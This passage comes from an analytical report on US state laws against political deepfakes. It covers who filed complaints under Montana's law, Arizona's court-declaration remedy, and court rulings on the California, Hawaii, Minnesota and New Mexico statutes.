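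The complaint to the commissioner carries a different risk because Montana's penalty rises with each "sufficiency finding", the commissioner's conclusion that a complaint has enough support, whereas penalties in Michigan and Minnesota rise only after a conviction within the previous five years. Montana's commissioner must refer a second finding for prosecution as a misdemeanor and a third as a felony. The act sets no time limit and requires no conviction between findings. Read literally, it could allow three complaints about one mailing to move a committee from a civil penalty to a felony referral before any court had ruled. A prosecutor would still have to prove the felony at trial, and a commissioner might combine the complaints into one finding.

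A legislature can guard against some of these dangers, as Michigan's did. It required judges to screen lawsuits under its ban before the accused has to answer, and to dismiss frivolous ones. It also prohibited preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders made before a judge decides the whole case. Incumbents therefore cannot use the ban to quickly block an ad that later turns out to be lawful, but many victims of real fraud, including challengers, will have no civil remedy until after the election. Minnesota, by contrast, lets a candidate seek an injunction against someone who is "reasonably believed to be about to violate" the law, before anyone has seen the item.

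### Arizona's declaration

Under Arizona's HB 2394 (2024), a candidate can get a judge's statement that a recording or image is fake, but almost no other remedy. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it 29–0, and the final House vote was 57–0, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394*. Arizona also enacted a separate label law for political deepfakes, SB 1359, that year, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

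The Arizona Legislature's *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* lets a candidate ask for a preliminary declaration, and the judge must rule within two court days of receiving the request. The candidate must prove by clear and convincing evidence that someone published a convincing fake without the candidate's consent. In addition, either the publisher must have failed to make clear that the item was fake or disputed, or the item's falsity must not have been obvious. The publisher has a right to be heard, but the judge can still rule if the publisher does not appear.

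The judge cannot order anyone to take down a fake of a candidate or to pay the candidate damages. Those remedies exist only for sexual fakes of people who are not public figures, and only if the publisher knew that the fake was not real or failed to correct it within 21 days of finding out. A preliminary declaration has no weight later in the case. Either side can ask for a jury, which decides the question from scratch, and the candidate then has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

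Kolodin told This Is Tucson that he wanted to start with "the mildest possible way" to address the problem. He did not want judges to order removals after a two-day proceeding, and an Arizona judge would struggle to enforce such an order against someone in another state anyway. He also said that a declaration avoids the difficult question of whether a fake is satire, but this is only partly true. The statute excludes parody, satire and criticism from its definition of a digital impersonation, so a judge may still have to decide whether a work is one of these. If the judge wrongly decides that it isn't, the work still stays online in Arizona, whereas a Montana judge must ban the ad and make the satirist pay the politician's lawyers.

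Ohio's experience with quick official findings is a reason for caution about Arizona's procedure, because a candidate could also put an Arizona declaration in an ad before the vote. But Arizona's procedure is fairer to the accused than Ohio's was, since it requires strong evidence and a judge's decision.

Ordinary Arizonans can also seek a declaration, but candidates have an easier path. Within 180 days of their election, candidates do not have to show any particular harm, while an ordinary person must show, for example, serious hardship, irreparable damage to reputation or that the fake depicts a crime. Challengers and incumbents both get this advantage, but officials who are not running do not.

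Candidates with more money still have an advantage. Kolodin suggested that campaign workers could sometimes prove a fake by testifying that the candidate was somewhere else. He acknowledged that other cases would need a technical expert, and that a presidential campaign might already have one on staff. A challenger for the state legislature might not find one in two days. Even with a declaration, the challenger has to get voters to hear about it, and reporters are more likely to cover a ruling about a governor than one about a legislative candidate.

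## Who has brought complaints under the laws

The clearest record of people using a political deepfake law comes from Montana's 2026 Republican primaries. Dan Bartel, a former Republican state senator, runs the political committee Accountability in State Government. In April the committee mailed voters altered photographs of Republican candidates. Three people complained to Christopher Gallus, the state's commissioner of political practices, and Bartel sued to block the law.

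### The mailers

Two of the mailers showed Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. Both images started as real photographs. The text accused the two candidates of joining "every Democrat" in voting for grants to groups "pushing woke nonsense".

The votes described in the mailer were real, but the description left out a lot. They were for House Bill 9, which funds museums, symphonies and other arts organizations. Drew found in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that the 2023 version passed 95–5 in the House and 37–12 in the Senate, both under Republican control, and that Bartel had voted for it. Bartel's lawyer, Matthew Monforton, replied that Bartel now considered that vote a mistake. A deepfake law doesn't address this part of the mailer, since the committee could have made the same accusation beside an unaltered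 photograph.

A third mailer attacked Llew Jones over a vote to raise the gas tax. It showed Jones at a pump with dollar bills pouring from the nozzle and fuel priced at an "arm" and a "leg".

### Who complained

Carlson complained first, and she was not an incumbent. She had served in the 2021 and 2023 sessions but lost her 2024 primary, so she was out of office when the legislature passed the deepfake law in 2025. In 2026 she ran to return to the state House against Randy Chamberlin, a businessman and former county party chairman. According to Flathead Beacon's *Doctored images of legislative candidates spur complaint* (2026), she filed on a Monday, which would have been April 20. *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus* (Gallus, 2026) gives April 28 as the earliest date his office received any of the three complaints.

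Albus was a sitting state representative running against Mark Wicks for a state Senate seat, so he did not hold the office at stake either. In April he called politics "a full-contact sport" and said he would not file a complaint because he did not want to "dignify" the mailers, but he had changed his mind by early May.

The third complainant, Ross Fitzgerald, was the treasurer of a rival committee, Conservatives4MT, and chaired the Republican Party in Teton County. Thomas reports in *Commissioner of Political Practices fields several complaints about doctored images* that Fitzgerald complained on May 4 about the mailers attacking Jones, who, like Albus, was a state representative running for the Senate.

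None of the three complainants held the office they were seeking, and only Albus held any seat in the legislature. Several accounts overstate how much the case resembled incumbents silencing a critic. Bartel's lawsuit counted three legislators among the complainants. His lawyers' *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) later referred to "multiple sitting members", and *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) calls Carlson a state representative.

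Linda Reksten, an incumbent House member, was running in a competitive primary when voters in her district received a similar mailer, with the same kind of button and flag. Reksten disavowed the policies it attributed to her and told a reporter that its makers must think her constituents were "really gullible". As of mid-May, she had not filed a complaint.

### Whether the images fooled anyone

Carlson had evidence that people believed the picture. Two members of her church asked why she was wearing a "she/her" pin. When she went to have her complaint notarized, the notary, who had known her for 27 years, asked the same question and said she had been thinking of taking down her Carlson campaign sign. Carlson persuaded her that the picture was false, but a candidate cannot do that with every voter who gets a mailer.

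By contrast, the people Albus spoke to did not believe the images and were disgusted by them. Both accounts come from the candidates, and people who talk to a candidate about a mailer are not a random sample of voters. Still, Carlson's account shows that the picture was realistic enough to mislead people who knew her well.

Carlson told Drew that the law required people to disclose that they had altered her photograph, which Bartel had not done, but did not stop them from altering it or lying about her. The law's main sponsor, Janet Ellis, defended it the same way in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026), saying, "It just requires disclosure." Carlson also spoke of her own interest, telling Drew, "My reputation is my possession and I will defend it."

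Monforton explained the complaints much more harshly. He called Montana legislators "the biggest crybabies in the nation" and argued that the law's true aim was "insulating legislators from criticism of their voting records". His explanation fits Albus better than Carlson, who had no vote on the law, and it does not explain why Reksten let the matter go.

### A fight within one party

Ellis is a Democrat, but everyone in the dispute over Bartel's mailers was a Republican. The two committees belonged to opposing factions of the party, and neither was a poorly funded outsider group.

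Most of Accountability in State Government's money came through two other committees, according to the Flathead Beacon. Both had received large sums from a committee whose treasurer was Matt Regier, the president of the state Senate. Regier said that what happened to the money afterward was "out of my hands", though he openly wanted to influence the primaries. So Bartel was attacking sitting legislators partly with money that had passed through the Senate president's committee.

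Conservatives4MT spent more than $2 million on Republican legislative primaries, according to the Montana GOP's *Montana COPP Determines Left-Wing Dark Money Groups Violated Law* (2026). The state party is not a neutral source, because it opposed the committee and regarded it as a front for left-wing donors.

In Montana, each faction had allies in office, and the factions used the deepfake law against each other. Critics who see such laws as self-protection usually picture officials on one side and a challenger or citizen on the other. Donna Elford of Helena soon filed a deepfake complaint against Fitzgerald's own committee over mailers in several Senate races, including some about Zack Wirth, who was running against Jones, and Barry Usher, an incumbent senator.

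### From complaint to dismissal

Gallus accepted all three complaints against Bartel's committee, but that was little evidence that they had merit. The office has five days to decide whether a complaint meets basic requirements, and Gallus said it errs toward accepting complaints so that voters without a lawyer aren't disadvantaged. The policy also lets anyone who fills in the form correctly make a critic respond to the state.

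The committee's first response was due on May 8. On May 6, Bartel and the committee sued Gallus, the state attorney general and a county attorney in federal court. Gallus then extended the deadline to May 18 at Monforton's request, and extended it again because the law was new and the lawsuit was pending. He did not ask for a formal response until July 30. It arrived on August 10, with a request that he either dismiss the complaints or wait for the court.

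By then voters had long since chosen their nominees. Neither Carlson nor Bartel got a ruling before the June 2 primary on whether the mailer was legal. Bartel caused part of the delay, but a process this slow would have been just as useless to a candidate whose opponents had fabricated a confession to a crime.

On August 20, Gallus said in a court filing that dismissal was appropriate because the mailers were satire. He relied on dictionary definitions of satire as the use of humor, wit or sarcasm to criticize or expose wrongdoing. He wrote that the mailers used "humorous or outlandish images", such as the big pronoun buttons and the pump spilling money, to draw attention to voting records.

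This reasoning is convincing for the gas pump, since no real pump lists its price as "an arm and a leg." It is weaker for the buttons and flags, because people do wear pronoun buttons and carry pride flags, and Carlson's acquaintances thought that she had. Gallus considered the purpose of the images, while Carlson's evidence was about what voters believed. An image can be satirical and still fool people. Montana's law exempts satire without defining it, so Gallus could dismiss the complaints without deciding whether anyone had been deceived.

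A federal judge was due to hear Bartel's request for an injunction the next morning. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), Adam Schulman, who represented Bartel with Monforton, suggested that the state was trying to avoid a ruling on the law. That is plausible, because while the complaints were still open, the attorney general's lawyers had already argued in court that the mailers were clearly satire. But Gallus had received Bartel's formal response only ten days earlier, so the timing could also be innocent.

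### The injunction

Judge Susan Watters ruled for Bartel and the committee on September 16. Because the complaints would soon be closed, she first had to decide whether the plaintiffs still had anything to fear. Lutey reported that she found they did, because of the primary complaints and how Gallus had handled them. The complaints therefore gave Bartel the evidence he needed to have the law blocked.

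She then found that the plaintiffs were likely to win their First Amendment claim. According to Ibrahim, she pointed to the part of the definition that covers media made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. A rule based on that intent burdens attacks and leaves most praise alone, which raises the problem of viewpoint discrimination. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as one that "requires disclaimers on negative political ads".

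Bartel's lawyers, Monforton and Schulman, had made this argument in July in their *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The state could have replied that the definition also covers media made to "otherwise deceive a voter", which would include some flattering fakes. By their account, the state offered no defense on this point.

The lawyers had also argued that a law of this kind is invalid against everyone if it fails strict scrutiny. Watters's order is narrower. It bars the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*), but the state can still enforce it against others. One likely reason for the narrower order is *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court sharply limited federal judges' power to protect people who are not parties to a case.

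The order let Bartel's committee send out altered images without a label for the November election, while Conservatives4MT still had to label its own or risk a penalty. Bartel's lawyers told the court that the committee's general-election material included an attack on a sitting state senator over the gas tax, so the order did free criticism of at least one officeholder from the labeling requirement. It may not protect the committee completely, because Montana also lets an aggrieved candidate sue, and an order that restrains state officials does not obviously stop such a suit in state court.

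The injunction is preliminary, so Watters has yet to make a final decision on the law. The state had 30 days to appeal, and there appears to be no report that it did.

### An incumbent's complaint

Another Montana complaint fits the self-protection critique better than any of those against Bartel, though it attracted far less attention. In May 2026, State Representative John Fitzpatrick complained about a 30-second video by Trish Schreiber, a candidate for House District 76. Fitzpatrick appears to have been defending that seat, in which case an incumbent was using the law directly against a challenger.

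Schreiber's video paired Barack Obama's 2008 remark about people who "cling to guns or religion" with Fitzpatrick's words on the House floor to argue that both men had insulted rural Montana. Fitzpatrick called it an AI deepfake. He objected that he had never been photographed with Obama and that someone had used AI to make his photograph less attractive.

In her response to the commissioner, Schreiber (2026) denied using AI. She wrote that the photograph was Fitzpatrick's official legislative portrait with a color treatment, and that the video and audio came from the state's own recording of the House floor. She had slowed his voice to match the caption on the screen. The two men appeared in separate frames of the video, so in her view she had never claimed that they had met.

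If Schreiber's account is accurate, a legislator used a law against fabricated speech to challenge an ad made from his real speech. But that is only her side of the dispute, and showing that she did not use AI would not settle it, because Montana's law covers fakes made with any digital technology. Slowing down a recording can change how a speaker comes across, as the 2019 Pelosi video showed. The commissioner would have had to decide whether Schreiber's edits gave viewers a fundamentally different impression of what Fitzpatrick had said or done.

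She sent her response on June 4, two days after the primary.

### The tally

| Complainant | Position in 2026 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Carlson | Former legislator running for the state House | Accountability in State Government | Commissioner found the mailer satirical |
| Eric Albus | State representative running for the state Senate | Accountability in State Government | Commissioner found the mailer satirical |
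| Ross Fitzgerald | Treasurer of a rival committee | Accountability in State Government | Commissioner found the mailers satirical |
| Donna Elford | Helena resident, not known to be a candidate | Conservatives4MT | No longer pending; decision unclear |
| John Fitzpatrick | State representative, apparently seeking reelection | Trish Schreiber, a candidate | No longer pending; decision unclear |

None of the five deepfake complaints was still pending in the Montana Commissioner of Political Practices' *Docket of Formal Complaints* (2026) when the office updated it on November 4, the day after the general election. Case numbers for campaign complaints had reached 29 for the year by then, so at least a sixth of them were about deepfakes, which is a lot for a law in its first major election.

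This tally covers only Montana, where the commissioner posts complaints online and they are easy to find. In other states, complaints may be in the files of a prosecutor or an election agency, and a lawsuit in a county court may never be reported in the news. A full search of those records, going back to the first laws in 2019, could turn up more cases and change the findings.

In the best-known court cases in other states, by contrast, speakers sued officials to block a law. The California and Hawaii rulings came from such suits. In August 2026 the satire site The Babylon Bee sued the members of New Mexico's ethics commission (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). In Minnesota, a federal appeals court allowed a challenge by someone who had reposted a political video, although nobody had filed a complaint against her. These suits are evidence that speakers fear the laws,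 but they don't show which politicians use them.

The most famous American deepfake, the fake Biden robocalls of January 2024, is also excluded from the tally because New Hampshire had not yet passed its deepfake law. Prosecutors therefore charged Steven Kramer, who arranged the calls, with felony voter suppression. Monforton and Schulman cite the indictment as proof that states can manage without deepfake laws, but a jury acquitted Kramer in 2025, which weakens their argument.

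### What five complaints can show

Incumbents' share of the complaints ranges from 20 to 80 percent depending on how one counts, so supporters and critics of the laws could each cite an accurate figure that suits their case. Only one of the five complainants, Fitzpatrick, appears to have held the office at stake. Two, Fitzpatrick and Albus, were sitting legislators. Four of the five complaints concerned material about at least one sitting legislator, because Fitzgerald complained about attacks on Jones and Elford's complaint included mailers about Usher.

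Neither percentage means much. All five complaints come from one state in one spring, and four grew out of the same feud. Even if they were a random sample of complaints nationwide, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share filed by incumbents would run from about 1 to 72 percent.

At least three incumbents appeared in the disputed or similar Montana material: Reksten, Usher and Fitzpatrick. Only Fitzpatrick is known to have complained personally. This does not suggest that incumbents were unusually quick to complain, but a few more mailers could reverse that impression.

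The Montana record rules out some sweeping claims. People outside office use these laws, as Carlson did. Officeholders use them too, sometimes against material that is probably lawful and at least once, it seems, against a challenger. The satire exemption eventually worked for Bartel, but only after almost four months and a federal lawsuit. No complainant in the table is known to have obtained a penalty, a label or a correction before the primary.

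### Why a law may produce no complaints

If a state with a political deepfake law has no complaints on record, its supporters may conclude that the law is working and its critics that it is scaring people into silence. It may also be that nobody has bothered to use it. Suppose campaigns in a state published 100 convincing deepfakes in the last election before the law took effect. Each of these outcomes would produce the same number of complaints:

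| What happened after the law | Deepfakes published | With a label | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns complied | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Campaigns were deterred | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Nobody used the law | 100 | 0 | 0 |

To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher would have to collect the ads themselves. Deterrence is the hardest to measure, because a drop from 100 deepfakes to 20 could mean 80 fewer frauds, 80 fewer jokes or some mixture. The researcher would also need to compare the state with similar ones that had no law, in case deepfakes were becoming less common anyway.

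Montana has small examples of the third outcome. Reksten had grounds for a complaint at least as good as Carlson's but is not known to have filed one. Albus almost didn't file one, and his first reason, that a complaint would dignify the mailer, probably occurs to many politicians. Carlson had ignored similar attacks in 2024 and regretted it after she lost.

Complaints are also scarce partly because several of the laws are new and many apply only near an election. Other disputes never become public. A candidate's lawyer can send a threatening letter, as one did to Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, and if the recipient withdraws the ad, no agency will record the dispute. Such letters could stop a malicious fake or a fair joke, and they may well be more common than formal complaints.

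## How courts have ruled on the laws

Federal judges have ruled against political deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Courts hearing lawsuits over Minnesota's and New Mexico's laws have not yet decided whether they violate the First Amendment. No federal appeals court appears to have decided that question about any political deepfake law.

Judges seldom strike down a law because of why legislators passed it, though many challengers believe that deepfake laws exist to protect politicians. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a protester who burned a draft card, the Supreme Court declined to strike down a law on that basis, partly because legislators who vote for the same bill may have different reasons. Lawyers who challenge a deepfake law therefore concentrate on what it restricts and how clearly it does so. Evidence of self-interest, such as a governor's angry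 post, may appear in a case without affecting the result.

### California's ban on deceptive election media

Christopher Kohls sued on September 17, 2024, the day Governor Newsom signed AB 2839. Newsom's post about the Harris parody was the first exhibit to the complaint, according to the docket in Pollard (2025), *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law fifteen days later, without oral argument.

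California's lawyers defended AB 2839 as a ban on knowing lies that cause tangible harm, a kind of ban that *Alvarez* seems to allow. In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024), Judge Mendez replied that the harms covered by *Alvarez* were ones the law already recognized, such as invasion of privacy, and not a general injury to elections. He also rejected the comparison with defamation, because a fake could break this law merely by being "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects". He suggested that even AI-generated estimates of voter turnout might count as undermining confidence in an election's result. That example is doubtful, because the law covered only fakes of candidates, officials, ballots, voting sites and election equipment.

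The law had to pass strict scrutiny, and Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections. But he called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and it failed because the state had less restrictive alternatives, meaning ways to achieve its aim while limiting less speech. He named three: counter speech, or answering a lie with the truth; existing lawsuits for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement; and label requirements, if they were narrow enough.

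Mendez recounted Newsom's post and wrote that the legislature had passed AB 2839 in response to Kohls's videos. That was at best an overstatement, since the bill was months old when Kohls posted the Harris parody, but Mendez's legal reasoning did not depend on it. He came closest to the self-protection critique when he quoted Justice Samuel Alito's warning that letting government judge political truth opens "the door for the state to use its power for political ends". Because the warning is about what officials could do with such a law, Mendez did not have to decide what California's officials had wanted.

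#### The final judgment

The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, another humorist, joined the case, and Mendez ruled for all three plaintiffs on August 29, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) also found viewpoint discrimination, because AB 2839 punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Mendez called such distinctions the "essence of viewpoint discrimination", a phrase from *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks.

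The finding that the law discriminated by viewpoint weakened California's fallback argument. The state had asked Judge Mendez to weigh the law's lawful uses, such as stopping fraud, against its unlawful ones. He answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it, so its lawful uses cannot save it. The legislature's decision to ban attacks but not flattery therefore helped to bring down the whole statute, and nobody had to prove why legislators had made that choice.

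The part of the judgment on viewpoint discrimination comes closest to the critique that incumbents write these laws to protect themselves, but the two ideas are different. A law that protected only challengers from damaging fakes would still discriminate by viewpoint, because it would restrict attacks but not praise, yet it would not entrench incumbents.

Mendez also objected to the clause that let any recipient of a fake sue, which he said would allow almost anyone "to act as a censorship czar". He found the law too vague because people cannot predict what will hurt a candidate. For example, a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and anger everyone else. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody, the lawyer took no position, although the state had earlier argued that a voter could have thought the video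 was real.

Mendez does not mention Newsom's post in the judgment. He describes AB 2839 as "well intentioned but constitutionally infirm", which is hard to reconcile with any claim that he found California's politicians were protecting themselves. He gave the legislature's choice "minimal deference" because the First Amendment rests on mistrust of government. Chief Justice Roberts had refused deference in the *Cruz* campaign finance case for a more specific reason, that legislators might be shielding themselves from challengers.

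The order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs, but not against anyone else. Anyone else sued under the law could have cited the order's reasoning, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. California rewrote the law in September 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on the new version.

### Section 230 and California's platform law

Kohls and The Babylon Bee also challenged AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove some deepfakes of candidates after users reported them. Elon Musk's social media company X and the video site Rumble filed their own suits, which Mendez combined with the first. In November 2024 the state agreed to pause enforcement of AB 2655 while the case continued.

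Spoto (2025) reports in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* that the plaintiffs argued the law violated the First Amendment because it would push platforms to censor their users. They also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law under which a website may not be treated as the publisher of material that somebody else provides. If a user posts a defamatory video on X, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not X. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws.

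Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230 on August 5, 2025, so he did not need to decide the free speech question. California had argued that the deepfakes were lies that the First Amendment does not protect. Even if that was true, it did not answer the Section 230 argument, because Section 230 shields platforms from liability even when their users' posts are unlawful.

The AB 2655 ruling does not show whether legislators were protecting themselves. It helps satirists indirectly, since platforms have no legal reason under AB 2655 to delete their work, but it gives satirists no defense if someone sues them personally. Because the protection comes from Section 230 rather than the First Amendment, Congress could remove it by passing an ordinary law.

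### Hawaii's "risk" of harm

The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien sued Hawaii over its election deepfake law in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Satirical Babylon Bee Sues Over Hawaii Election Deepfake Law* (2025). Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the law in January 2026, shortly before its restrictions for that year's election would have begun.

Park held that the law had to pass strict scrutiny because it required only a "risk" of harm and so went beyond defamation and fraud. She agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. But according to extracts from her order in The Volokh Conspiracy, the state's lawyers did not dispute that less restrictive alternatives existed. They argued only that these would be "less effective", and the legislative record did not show whether lawmakers had considered any.

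Park discussed several alternatives to Hawaii's law. The state could answer false videos with facts, keep a public database of deceptive material, or teach people to recognize deepfakes. It could also use existing laws, including an election fraud law that covers knowingly false statements about when and where to vote or about a candidate's withdrawal. The state's lawyers did not directly respond to the point about existing laws, and their concession about defamation counted against them.

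Acts Social also quotes the order's objections that the law imposed "different obligations on different speakers" and that its compulsory label would have changed the message of the plaintiffs' satire.

In her analysis of vagueness, Park wrote that the law's test of risk depended on the "value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency" and might lead officials to single out some viewpoints. This is the most direct statement about biased enforcement in any of these rulings, and it fits the fear that officials will pursue their critics. But Park was describing a danger in the law's wording, and did not find that any Hawaii official had enforced it unfairly or that legislators had passed it to protect themselves.

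The plaintiffs' lawyers went much further in public. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025) describes laws like this one as, in practice, "about protecting politicians from criticism". Hawaii did not appeal. In May 2026 it agreed to settle the case and pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, so no higher court will review Park's reasoning.

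### The states' best arguments

California and Hawaii relied on similar expert evidence. California's expert, R. Michael Alvarez, said political deepfakes can change how people vote, discourage them from voting and make them doubt election results. Experts for both states called deepfakes "sticky", meaning roughly that they stay in people's minds, and said they spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. Hawaii's expert also stressed how realistic they are.

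The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii replied that written misinformation can also convince people, stay with them and spread quickly. In California, the plaintiffs pointed to X's chatbot, Grok, and to Community Notes, a system in which X users write and rate corrections. Their experts said that such crowdsourced corrections reduce the spread of false posts and already work on a large scale.

If written lies do as much damage as fake videos, a state has less reason to single out the videos. But equal damage would not show that corrections reach voters in time. Neither judge settled the disagreement between the experts. Park wrote only that counter speech "appears to be a viable" alternative. Because strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, uncertain evidence favors the speaker.

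States could make a stronger argument for a ban that covered only the last days before an election. Mendez quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 opinion that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time" to expose it. There usually is time in the 120 days before an election that California's law covered, or in the nine months that Hawaii's covered. A state that banned convincing fakes only in the last three days could argue that there was too little time to expose them, and the usual objection, that opponents can simply reply, would be much weaker. The state would still have to show that the ban was not vague or biased against criticism.

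The alternatives to a ban also have drawbacks. Hawaii's expert agreed that education helps people spot deepfakes but said it would take more resources than a ban. Park rejected this objection because a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". A state database of deceptive videos would let officials decide which attacks on officials to flag. The database would be far less dangerous than a ban because people could ignore it without penalty, but officials would still have a conflict of interest.

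### Why Minnesota's law has no ruling

Minnesota's ban has no exemption for satire or labeled material. It is still in force more than three years after the legislature passed it, mainly because its challengers have had trouble getting a court to consider their free speech claims.

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which here means showing that the law really threatens them. To get a preliminary injunction, they must also show that they need help before the case ends. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Christopher Kohls and state representative Mary Franson, who had reposted the Harris parody, sought a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, and a county attorney. Judge Laura Provinzino denied the request in January 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that three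 judges of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed with her in February 2026.

The appeals court held that Kohls had no standing because the ban did not cover his video, whose title includes the word "parody." His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the title does not appear in the video. They argued that the law applies to videos based on how realistic they are and makes no exception for accompanying words. Their objection has some merit, since people often share a video without its title, as Musk did with this one. Mendez had reached the opposite conclusion about the same video under California's law, finding that its imitation of Harris's voice made it "falsely appear" authentic.

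Franson did have standing, but she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that this undercut the usual "sense of urgency", according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). That seems a little harsh, because the Harris parody did not exist for the first 14 of those months. She can still continue the lawsuit. In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked all the judges of the Eighth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to the timeline in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

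On the day she refused the injunction, Provinzino also excluded a declaration the state had submitted from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher and expert witness on the dangers of deepfakes. Hancock had used an AI chatbot to help draft the declaration, which cited academic articles that did not exist.

X also sued, in *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Provinzino paused X's constitutional claims during Kohls's appeal but let its Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December she ruled that X also lacked standing on the Section 230 claim. Minnesota punishes only people who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had offered no evidence that it spreads deepfakes with either intent. She wrote that X's lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument" (quoted in MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge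 To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X had an easier time challenging California's AB 2655 because that law imposed duties on platforms themselves.

X has since amended its complaint. Ellison has asked the court to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

These rulings were procedural, so they don't show that the law is constitutional, and none addressed legislators' motives. They may also do little to reassure satirists. An appeals court has said that Kohls's labeled parody is legal in Minnesota, but someone who wants to post an equally realistic joke without labeling it a parody has no such assurance. That person can probably challenge the law only by announcing a plan to do something that might be a crime.

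### The New Mexico lawsuit

The Babylon Bee avoided some of these difficulties in New Mexico by posting a video that it says breaks the law. On August 4, 2026, it published a mock travel advertisement for the state with an AI-made clip of David Thomson, a justice of the New Mexico Supreme Court. In the clip, Thomson rules against the First Amendment, the Second Amendment and any other amendment "that lets people do things". Thomson was on the November ballot, so the video mocked an incumbent seeking to stay in office. A week later, The Babylon Bee sued the seven members of the State Ethics Commission.

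New Mexico exempts satire from its ban on deceptive fakes but still requires satirists to label it (The Washington Times, 2026). A lawsuit challenges this labeling requirement. A state commission can seek fines of up to $1,000 per violation and $20,000 in total, even if the satirist did not mean to mislead anyone and nobody was likely to be fooled.

The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026) argues that the rule discriminates by viewpoint because it exempts fakes whose subject consents, which in practice means flattering ones. The rule is a better example than California's law of giving politicians control over what others may publish, but incumbents and challengers would have the same control over their own images.

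The motion also cites *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Kelly* (2021), which involved a Kansas law against using deception to get into farms and other animal facilities. A federal appeals court whose rulings bind New Mexico's federal judges held that a lie loses some First Amendment protection only if it directly causes a legally recognized harm. New Mexico's label rule does not require any harm. According to the motion, the state's attorney general has acknowledged that the law probably violates the First Amendment.

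According to the Babylon Bee's complaint, legislative leaders appoint four of New Mexico's commissioners, those four choose two more, and the governor appoints a retired judge as chair. The commission cannot act unless at least two members from each of the state's two largest parties agree. That should make it difficult for one party to pursue the other's satirists. The complaint does not rely on a claim that the commissioners are biased, and no ruling in the case appears to have been reported.

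### What a narrower law would contain

Mendez suggested several ways California could have written a narrower law. It could have covered only false speech that actually interferes with, coerces or intimidates voters, or only speech about facts that anyone can check, such as the date and place of voting. Or it could have let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had actually harmed them.

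On the rule about voting details, Mendez cited the law professor Eugene Volokh's article *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?* (2024), which suggests that narrow bans on lies about election procedures "might pose fewer problems". According to Mendez, Volokh thinks lies about campaigns and government officials should be immune from liability. A law limited to lies about election procedures would protect voters from a fake call about a polling place but would not protect a politician from a fake bribery video.

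In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026) concludes from the Hawaii case that legislators should choose the method that restricts the least speech and should leave room for satire. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in court, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials or misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that the California law "sweeps more broadly". A legislature could write a law closer to those older ones.

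Judges have been less clear about labels. In 2024, Mendez suggested a narrower label rule and left in force a requirement that candidates who faked their own voices include a spoken label. In 2025 he struck down that requirement too, because it singled out one kind of speaker, and held that compulsory labels on noncommercial speech must pass strict scrutiny. He still seemed more open to a rule that applied to deceptive media in general than to one aimed at satire.

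The table combines these suggestions with what follows from the judges' objections.

| Narrower rule | Objection it answers | Likely effect on candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Cover false details about when, where and how to vote | The state is judging political opinions | No special protection for any candidate |
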